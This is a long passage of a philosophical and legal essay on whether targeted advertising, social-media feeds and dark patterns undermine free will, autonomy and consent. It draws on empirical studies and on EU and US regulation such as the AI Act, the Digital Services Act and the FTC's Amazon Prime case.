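Whether the campaign made anyone unfree depends on how each of the 20,000 decided, not on how many others also changed their minds. If all of them chose freely, the campaign took away nobody's free will.

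### Predicting a total and controlling a person

The company might have known almost exactly how many people would buy its shoes. If each of ten million people has a 2.2 per cent chance of buying and they decide independently, there is a 95 per cent chance that the number of buyers will be within about 900 of 220,000. But the company's best guess about any one person is still that she won't buy. About one in eleven buyers needed the campaign to persuade them, and the company can't tell which ones.

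Long before the internet, people worried that steady yearly totals of human acts cast doubt on free will. In 1857 the historian Henry Thomas Buckle pointed out that the number of suicides in London, and even the share of letters posted without an address, hardly changed from year to year. He took this as evidence that general laws of society govern such acts. But the number of weddings in a large city is also fairly steady, even though most couples think about whether to marry, so a steady total doesn't show that individuals acted without deliberating.

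The company raised the total as well as predicting it, and would presumably have raised it less with a smaller budget, so it had some control over how many people bought shoes. But it didn't need any particular person to buy them. To control a particular person, it would have needed to be able to get *her* to buy them, and to try something else if she didn't, as the manipulators in philosophers' thought experiments can.

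Control over a total can still matter a great deal. Suppose the ten million people are voters, and a candidate is set to lose by 15,000 votes. A campaign then persuades 20,000 people who would have stayed at home to vote for her, and she wins. Every voter may have chosen freely, but the campaign has changed the government for all ten million. According to Dylan White's *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (2024), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar call such effects "stochastic manipulation", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. They worry about platforms shaping so many purchases that competition suffers and power collects in a few companies, and are less troubled by one person spending slightly more than she had budgeted.

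An influence matters more when it affects many people, but calling it manipulation requires a separate argument that something is wrong with how it works. An honest leaflet about hospital closures, for example, could bring 20,000 people to the polls and change the result without manipulating anyone.

### Many small influences on one person

Small influences can also add up within one life. Suppose a woman sees 20 advertisements a day, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of changing what she does. Over a year, she will see 7,300 advertisements, and they will change about 15 of her decisions. If she buys a different shampoo and a few extra pizzas, her life will be much the same. But if all 15 decisions use up evenings she had set aside for a course, she may drop out of it. Graff thinks this kind of pattern reduces autonomy.

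Brown adds that people who repeatedly fail to act on their second-order desires gradually form their characters through habits they themselves consider bad. A series of small failures can therefore affect what kind of person someone becomes.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, discuss how Uber's software encouraged drivers to overwork. Uber raises fares when and where drivers are scarce, and passes some of the extra money to the drivers. In 2016 it introduced a scheme, with levels from Bronze to Platinum, that gave these higher rates automatically to drivers who had completed enough rides the week before. One driver described completing 94 rides in about three days, fuelled by coffee, and said that "you're always chasing platinum". Rubel and colleagues argue that such rewards lead drivers to act against their basic values, even when this harms their health.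 They are less troubled by the language app Duolingo, which sends lapsed users pictures of its mascot in tears, because those users presumably value learning a language.

The driver's story is weak evidence that the scheme damaged his capacity to choose. He was working for more money, like anyone who accepts too much overtime, and he might have gone home if the bonus had been smaller. It would be better evidence if, after the scheme ended, drivers who had chased bonuses for a year found it harder to stop working than drivers who had never been offered them.

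Repeated influence can also be welcome. As Brown points out, people have always become who they are partly by following the recommendations of friends and relatives. A friend who suggests a run every Saturday for ten years may change someone's life more than any app. Such a change is a loss of autonomy if it goes against what the person would endorse on reflection or weakens their ability to reflect.

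### Whether people see fewer options

*The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises Raz's view that autonomy requires appropriate mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz imagines a man who falls into a pit and must spend the rest of his life there, with enough food to survive. The man can decide whether to eat now or later, and whether to scratch his ear. Even if he decides these things well, he is hardly the author of his life.

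The philosopher Fay Niker applied this condition to targeted advertising in Justice Everywhere's *On ‘negotiating the balance between personal freedom and really cool free stuff’*. In one of her examples, a television character takes a drink out of the fridge, and software has edited the scene so that one viewer sees a Diet Coke while another, in a different country, sees a brand of iced tea. Niker argues that the common defence of advertising, that it tells consumers what the market offers, fails if software shows people only things similar to what they have already searched for or bought.

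Holmen replies that an advertisement for one shampoo leaves the others available. He has some sympathy with Thomas Hurka's view that people must also know about their options, but he thinks it is an open empirical question whether personalised advertisements ever convince anyone that there are no alternatives. Readers of Niker's post raised similar doubts. One pointed out that people also hear about products from friends and reviews, and another said that Netflix and Amazon had introduced him to things he would never have found otherwise. Niker accepted that Raz's condition didn't fully support her argument.

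These replies are convincing about shampoo. A hundred kinds of shampoo wouldn't have made the man in the pit much more autonomous, because he lacks a variety of things to do with his life. The argument is stronger when an advertisement is the main way people would learn about a job or a training course. Suppose software shows advertisements for engineering courses mostly to boys because they click more often. A girl who would have loved engineering may never consider it, and she won't know she has missed anything. The experiment with the travel article showed that Facebook's software can sort audiences by sex even when the advertiser hasn't asked it to.

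Influence on many people can also remove options. If a platform's recommendations move 20,000 purchases a year from a small chain of shoe shops to a large one, the small chain may close. Then even people who never saw a recommendation can't shop there. Holmen's reply doesn't cover this case, because the alternatives do not stay on sale. But shops have always closed when customers went elsewhere, and someone who can still buy shoes in ten other places has an adequate range of options in Raz's sense.

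A stricter standard would count more of these changes as losses. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that we should ask whether people's options are optimal, not merely adequate. Wall also sees some tension between a setting that supports autonomy and a market that keeps replacing old things with new ones. But Wall denies that there is a plausible case for providing everyone with even an adequate range. On this view, someone's options can fall short even if a platform has given her everything it owed her.

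### Power that nobody uses

Rubel and colleagues describe a woman living under a regime that lets her vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody interferes with her, but she still seems unfree because her vote depends on his goodwill. According to the republican theory of freedom (unrelated to the US Republican Party), people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Philip Pettit, who defends this theory, says interference must be "robustly" absent, meaning it would be absent however friendly or hostile other people were. Republicans call the lack of this security "domination".

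Suppose that Sharely's owner, Telos, has never favoured a candidate. It could decide to do so next year by changing which posts its users see, perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing. A republican can object to this power before Telos influences anyone. Benn and Lazar have a similar worry about power.

One reply is that users can leave Sharely much more easily than the woman can escape her husband's authority. Leaving helps the individual user, but someone who deletes the app will still live under whatever government the remaining users help to elect. It would also be odd to single out Telos, since newspaper owners have long been able to favour candidates. Republican theorists can accept this point and object to any such power that nobody can check, whoever holds it.

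However, Telos must actually have the power. A husband who can forbid his wife to vote has complete control over whether she votes. By contrast, the experiments on political advertising and feeds found that effects on opinions were modest or too small to detect, and none established an effect on votes. If a company's best efforts would sway hardly anyone, its power over elections is small, though it could still decide a close one. Its power over what people see is much greater, because it can control that without persuading them.

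Rubel and colleagues don't think domination explains the cases that concern them most. They say that Uber's drivers, viewers whom YouTube has led to conspiracy theories, and people who accept contracts they can't realistically read are not subject to arbitrary exercises of power. They therefore propose a broader ideal of freedom, "ecological non-domination", which requires that people be undominated and also able to act effectively on beliefs and values they formed without undue influence.

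The concession about power seems too generous to the companies. One of Rubel and colleagues' examples is Brainly, a homework site whose contract lets it change the terms at any time without notice. That looks like a small case of the power republicans object to. Combining the two requirements also makes it harder to say what someone has lost. Rubel and colleagues mention Russian oligarchs, who can buy football clubs and yachts but may go to prison if they fall out with the government. An oligarch can have plenty of control over his own choices and still be at the government's mercy.

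### Services that people would prefer not to exist

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured in money how much American college students wanted a world without TikTok or Instagram. They recruited more than 1,000 students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the main analysis. They asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then asked how much users would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, for all participating students at their university to deactivate together. The answers could affect real payments, so students had a reason to be honest.

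| Average value for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to deactivate alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when the other participants have also been asked to deactivate | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would *pay* for all participants, themselves included, to deactivate | $24 | $6 |

TikTok looks like a valuable product in the first row of the table and a nuisance in the last. Both can be true because being the only one without TikTok is worse than living where nobody has it. The average user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had TikTok, and would lose another $55 by giving it up alone, for a total of $79. For Instagram, the total is $53. Each student therefore does better by staying, although many would do better still if everyone left.

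*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 per cent of the students who used TikTok and 46 per cent of those who used Instagram placed a negative value on the platform's existence. Asked why they still used it, 40 per cent of these TikTok users and 76 per cent of these Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. The students weren't simply tired of their phones, since only 5 per cent of respondents wanted to live in a world without map apps.

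The percentages are less certain than they look. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part. Those who refused may have liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who took part. The answers also depended on the question. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users placed a negative value on TikTok when money was at stake, only 33 per cent said outright that they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some of them would enjoy a month's break with their friends but wouldn't want to abolish the app.

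Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can use a service without being glad it exists. It isn't evidence of lost free will. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, such a trap can catch rational people who have no trouble controlling themselves. A student who stays on Instagram to hear about parties is responding sensibly to a reason. But she can't choose a campus where people arrange parties some other way, because that option depends on everyone else.

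The trap doesn't require targeting either, since students can create it just by joining. But it gives companies a reason to make life worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who doesn't have an iPhone. A company that does this on purpose starts to resemble the employer who kept workers on the island by preventing anyone from building boats, though a green bubble does far less harm.

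### White's case against the control argument

White thinks that critics of targeted influence have mostly relied on a different argument, which they rarely state in full. He calls it the control argument and reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Things around us can capture our attention automatically.
2. We can't prevent this from happening.
3. Platforms and targeted advertisements capture, and so control, our attention in this way.
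4. A sustained loss of control over our attention is harmful.
5. So platforms and targeted advertisements are harmful because they often make us lose control of our attention.

Two philosophers who defend a version of this argument quote a comedian who says she opens a book, blacks out and finds herself on Instagram. Many people will recognise the experience, but White thinks "control" is a misleading metaphor for it.

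He objects first that the argument depends on outdated psychology. Researchers used to divide attention into a voluntary kind, which follows a person's goals, and an automatic kind, which follows whatever is bright or loud. More recent work suggests that past experience, rewards and moods also guide attention, so the same notification affects people differently. He also objects that most advertisements fail. He cites the writer Tim Hwang, who reports that 44 per cent of people clicked on the first banner advertisements in 1994, while fewer than 1 per cent click on banner ones today.

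Neither objection is decisive. People can look at an advertisement without clicking on it, and ranked feeds do keep people on a platform for longer. Attention can also have many sources without being easier to control. White himself relies on a 2011 experiment in which Brian Anderson and colleagues taught people to associate a colour with winning money. When the colour later appeared in a task where it was irrelevant, it slowed them down. This looks very much like a brief capture of attention that people couldn't prevent.

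A bigger weakness in the control argument is the step from capturing people's attention to controlling what they do. People may not be able to help noticing when their phone buzzes, but they can usually decide not to spend the next hour on it. To show a loss of free will, defenders of the argument would need evidence that people can't make that decision.

### When a number replaces a value

White's alternative starts from what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Someone has a rich value that is hard to measure, such as health or friendship. A device or platform provides a simple number to represent it, and the number replaces that value in the person's reasoning. A Fitbit, for example, counts steps but not sleep or stress. Some people have cheated on exercise apps by raising their step count without exercising.

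If this goes on long enough, it can lead to value collapse. People stop paying attention to whatever the number leaves out, so they rarely see anything that would show them what is wrong with the number. White stresses that they can look elsewhere but have lost the motivation to do so.

Alice might have this problem even if she finally started to learn French. Suppose her app counts how many days in a row she has practised. She becomes proud of the count and starts choosing the shortest and easiest exercises to protect it. After a year she hasn't missed a day, but she still can't order lunch in French. She would change her methods if she had to give a talk in Paris, so she still responds to reasons. But her goal has changed from learning French to protecting the count, and she never decided to change it.

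White thinks that advertising can capture values too, even when few people buy anything. If enough people see advertisements that present a brand of trainers as cool, wearing them may make someone more popular. This can affect even a teenager who has never seen the advertisements, because their classmates have. An influence that barely affects each person can therefore change what everyone has to do to fit in.

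This account explains better than the control argument how people can lose autonomy without losing the ability to choose, but it has less evidence behind it. White admits that the colour experiment doesn't reflect life online very well, and evidence that rewards attract attention doesn't show that they replace people's values. Numbers had similar effects long before social media, for example on pupils who cared only about their marks. They can also serve people's values, since some people with step counters walk more and feel healthier.

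### What each argument would establish

Having power over people without interfering with them doesn't by itself reduce their free will in a choice or their autonomy over their lives, so the table below has a separate column for political freedom. Its entries assume that each argument's defenders are right about the facts.

| | Loss of free will in a choice | Less autonomy over a life | Political unfreedom |
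|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated influence** | Only if it damages the ability to respond to reasons | Yes, if it keeps displacing people's projects | No |
| **Fewer options** | No | Yes, if important ways of living disappear or stay unknown | Only if someone has unchecked power over the options |
| **Unaccountable power** | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| **Collective traps** | No | To some extent, because people can't choose the setting they would prefer | Only if someone has unchecked power to keep people in |
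| **Value collapse** | No | Yes | No |

These losses are different, so fixing one may not fix another. If Sharely's users gained full democratic control of the company and voted to keep the ranking as it is, they would no longer be at the mercy of Telos, but Alice would still spend her evenings looking at other people's parties.

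## What follows for blame, consent and the law

Alice's evenings mostly affect Alice. When targeted influence leads someone to harm another person, we also have to decide how much to blame them.

Suppose that for six weeks Graham sees posts in his feed falsely claiming that Victor, who lives two doors away, follows children home from school. Someone with a grudge against Victor wrote the posts with a chatbot and paid to show them to local parents who had been reading about crime. Graham shouts at Victor in the street, publishes his address online and finally throws a brick through his window.

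### Graham's possible excuses

Graham can say that he believed the posts. How far that excuses him depends on what he would have been right to do if they had been true. He would have been right to call the police, so he would deserve little blame if his false belief had led him only to do that. But he would still have had no right to throw the brick, so his belief that he was protecting children helps explain the attack without justifying it.

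Ignorance also excuses people only if they aren't to blame for being ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* compares two doctors who give a patient the wrong type of blood. One didn't double-check the chart because she was rushing to play golf. The other did check, but the laboratory had made a rare mistake, so only this doctor has an excuse.

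Graham resembles the golfer in that he never asked anyone else about Victor. But the philosopher Neil Levy argues that people can't examine most evidence for themselves and reasonably rely on what those around them believe. On his view, many people with false beliefs reason as well as anyone else, but in a polluted environment. That would describe Graham if fake accounts made the whole street seem worried. Michele Moody-Adams, writing about practices such as slavery, puts more weight on "affected ignorance", in which people avoid finding out what they would rather not know. Her explanation would fit Graham better if he already disliked Victor and scrolled past a denial from the school. Graham may also have repeated the story without believing it, to show whose side he was on, in which case he can't plead ignorance.

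Graham might instead say that he couldn't control himself. But he would presumably have put the brick down if a police officer had been standing beside him. Many people with addictions also hold back in front of the police, which is part of the evidence that their desires are not irresistible. Chandra Sripada has suggested that people with addictions are instead unreliable at noticing and correcting distorted impressions, such as the impression that they can't cope without the drug. After six weeks of posts, Graham might similarly have seen a threat whenever Victor waved at a child. If he could correct such impressions only occasionally, he had less control over his suspicions. That would more readily excuse him for crossing the road to avoid Victor than for attacking his house.

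The person who wrote the posts is to blame too, but this doesn't automatically make Graham less blameworthy. Two people who plan and carry out a burglary can both be fully to blame for it. It would still be outrageous for the writer to condemn Graham. Patrick Todd builds an argument for incompatibilism on reactions like this in *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012). Compatibilists have to say that manipulated people can be responsible but that their manipulators have lost the standing to blame them, and Todd argues that this explanation fails on compatibilist assumptions. In Graham's case it seems good enough, because the writer took part in the wrong and Victor, who didn't, can blame them both. (Moody, who justifies blame by its effects, would ask whether blaming Graham makes such attacks rarer.)

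### How people judge someone who was manipulated

Psychologists and philosophers have tested what ordinary people think of manipulated wrongdoers. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) gave 240 people a story about Bill, who thinks carefully, kills a woman he hates and fully endorses having done so. Half of them read that a scientist had taken Bill from an orphanage and secretly raised him to kill her. The other half read that the scientist had planned to do this, but another family adopted Bill and he came to hate her by chance. In the first group, 36 per cent agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent in the second.

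Participants who thought Bill hadn't acted freely also tended to think he had acted on false information, or that the killing didn't reflect who he was deep down. Statistically, these two beliefs accounted for 82 per cent of the difference between the groups. Sripada then gave 120 new people the manipulation story with an extra paragraph saying that Bill understood right and wrong and knew the truth about his victim. This time 66 per cent said he had acted of his own free will.

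Sripada concludes that people respond to damage to Bill's mind, as compatibilists would expect, and not to his lack of ultimate control over who he became. The extra paragraph is good evidence that damage matters. The statistical result is weaker evidence, partly because one question about Bill's deeper self was whether he killed only because the scientist wanted him to, which is close to asking whether the scientist had manipulated him. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Björnsson re-examined the question and found that most of the effect did not depend on these beliefs about damage. As incompatibilists had said, people seemed worried that factors outside the person's control ultimately explained the act.

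*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) examined the manipulator's intentions separately from the method of manipulation. It reports seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of the six stories used, a tourist drops something from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee, and a businessman jumps up, knocks over the table and kills a man. Ratings of the businessman did not reliably depend on whether a tourist or a pigeon dropped the object, whether it was dropped on purpose, or whether the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump. Three other changes did affect the ratings. The table gives average ratings across all six stories for versions in which the person in the businessman's position meant to kill. The scale runs from 1 to 7 and combines responsibility, free will, blame and causation.

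| What the researchers added | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The manipulator intends to make the other person act | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The manipulator also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The manipulator uses a mind-controlling drug or similar method | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Only the last change, which bypassed the person's normal reasoning, brought the average below the midpoint of the scale. The effects of intention may not be specific to manipulation, because the businessman's intentions lowered the tourist's ratings in much the same way.

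A manipulator's intentions can still change how people judge the person manipulated, even when that person's situation is the same. In an experiment in Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality*, a government destroys its country's food stores, and hungry workers raid a village and kill innocent people. Participants rated how much the workers deserved blame at 5.32 out of 7 when the government had destroyed the food by accident, and 4.35 when it had done so to provoke the raid. The workers knew of no plan in either version. Further experiments suggested that when the government had planned the raid, participants saw it as making the workers attack. How much participants blamed the government didn't explain the difference, so they weren't just shifting blame from the workers to the government.

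These results suggest that people would be a little more lenient toward Graham because the writer wanted to hurt Victor, rather than only to earn money from clicks. They would probably be much more lenient if they thought Graham had no chance to learn the truth. The largest effect in the table probably doesn't apply to him, because the posts worked by giving him false reasons, not by drugging him.

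Targeting might also affect these judgments by singling people out. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* proposes that manipulated people seem less free partly because no one else in their world is manipulated. If so, people may judge Graham less free than someone who read the same lies on a billboard, but if the lies affected both equally, being singled out would be a poor reason to blame him less.

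### Consent needs more than control

Nina has promised her friends never to share their phone numbers. An app shows her a confusingly worded question, and she taps the wrong button and uploads her whole contact list. Her friends can fairly be annoyed with her, because she could have read the question again. But the company can't claim that she agreed, because it wrote the question so that people would misread it.

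These judgments are consistent. How much we blame Nina depends on her control and on what she should have known. Consent gives someone permission to do what would otherwise be wrong, so it also matters how they obtained it. The woman who handed the robber her purse may have been in full control, but she didn't give him a right to keep it. A company therefore can't defend its consent screen by showing that its users had free will, and its critics don't have to show that the users lacked it.

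Consent can be valid even if the patient was influenced, since otherwise no surgeon could operate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most medical ethicists agree that manipulation invalidates consent, but they disagree about what counts as manipulation. One disputed case is a doctor who, like Gorin's, chooses between quoting a survival rate and a death rate to steer the patient. Some philosophers defend this because the doctor has to state the figure one way or the other. The encyclopedia responds with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

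The reply counts against the claim that unavoidable influences are always innocent, but it doesn't show that the doctor acted like Jones. Jones wanted to harm his rival, whereas the doctor may be trying to help a frightened patient. The doctor could also give both figures, and would then only have to choose which to mention first.

Some laws already require more than a free act for consent. European data protection law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". California's privacy law does not count an agreement obtained through dark patterns as consent. Under either law, a court could rule that Nina's tap was not valid consent without deciding whether she deserves her friends' anger.

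### How European law tests for a free choice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes beyond consent and bans some kinds of influence outright. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
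3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The second condition requires much less than a loss of free will. Graham could recognise reasons throughout, but the posts appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision about Victor. A company that used AI to run such a campaign would probably meet all four conditions, since the Act counts harm to other people. The writer with a grudge might be exempt, because the Act doesn't cover individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Sharely's advertisement would almost certainly not meet the last condition, because buying two concert tickets is not a significant harm.

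In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion and says that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative. It also accepts that a system might learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. This avoids some of the difficulty philosophers have had with algorithms and intention, although it fits awkwardly with the word "purposefully" in the ban.

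The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, has a lower threshold because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. Article 25 forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it sold blue ticks without properly checking who was behind the accounts, which could deceive users into thinking X had verified the accounts.

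But Article 25 doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law, so it excludes many ordinary dark patterns. It also isn't obvious that choosing when to show an advertisement counts as designing an interface. Other articles of the same law regulate targeting more directly. They bar platforms from using profiling to choose advertisements for users they know to be children, and from targeting anyone with profiling based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

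European consumer law is based mainly on a 2005 directive against unfair commercial practices, from which the AI Act took much of the wording of its second and third conditions. The directive's usual test is how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful. This test works well for a billboard, which everyone sees, but less well for targeted advertising, because software can find people who are less careful than average or who become less careful late at night.

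On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace this directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The act would apply directly in every member state and add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would blacklist certain dark patterns, require an off switch for addictive features and ban loot boxes (paid random rewards in video games) for minors, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would also outlaw false claims that a product has almost sold out and allow fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's global turnover for cross-border abuses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The proposal is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it.

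The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of their lost time. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that it still leaves too much of the work to users. An off switch helps people who know they want to stop and go looking for it, but it does less for someone like Alice, who may not notice that her feed is affecting her plans.

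### American cases about subscriptions

The United States has no general ban on manipulation, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Like Wertheimer's account of coercion, the unfairness test depends on what alternatives people had, so the FTC doesn't need to examine anyone's state of mind.

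The FTC's largest case of this kind was against Amazon, which it accused of signing people up for Prime without their consent and then making it hard to leave. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC had also tried to require all companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck down that rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step in making it. The FTC can still bring individual cases under a 2010 law that requires online sellers to get informed consent to recurring charges and offer a simple way to stop them.

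These cases are easier to prove than a case about Alice would be. An investigator can count the clicks needed to cancel Prime and ask people whether they knew they had joined. To show that an advertisement's timing distorted Alice's decision, the investigator would need to know what she would have done if she had seen it at another time.

### Sunstein's right against manipulation

In a 2025 book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies it to artificial intelligence, deepfakes, social pressure, "sludge" and nudges. Sludge means deliberate efforts to discourage people from doing something by making it harder than it needs to be. Nudges, an idea Sunstein had earlier introduced with the economist Richard Thaler, are subtle influences meant to help people choose better without forcing them.

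In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft*, Sunstein gave two reasons for such a right. Manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about what is good for them. He also warned that a general legal right could be vague and too broad, since the law doesn't forbid every lie or unkindness. He thought it was probably best to start by banning particular practices, especially those that take people's money much as a thief does.

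A common worry about rules like these is that they let officials overrule choices they think foolish. A regulator who considers loot boxes a waste of money could easily conclude that nobody would buy one without being manipulated, and describe a ban as protecting people's freedom. The AI Act invites this reasoning because regulators applying it must consider whether people would have decided otherwise and whether their decision harmed them. Sunstein's second reason counts against the regulator too, because she is also an outsider who may know less than players do about what they enjoy.

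The worry applies much less to rules about how companies get people to choose. A rule that cancelling must be as easy as joining works the same way for a gym, a newspaper and a betting site, and the regulator doesn't have to judge which is worth paying for. Anyone who wants to keep gambling can. A ban on loot boxes does take away a choice, but the Commission's proposal would limit the ban to minors, whose choices the law already restricts in many other ways.

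Default settings are a harder case. If lawmakers require platforms to turn off endless scrolling by default, many people will leave it off because they never open the settings. Such a law would answer some of Domínguez de Olazábal's criticism, but it would also use people's inertia to steer them, much as companies do now. The law would be easier to defend if surveys showed that most users wanted the feature off, and if turning it on took a single click.
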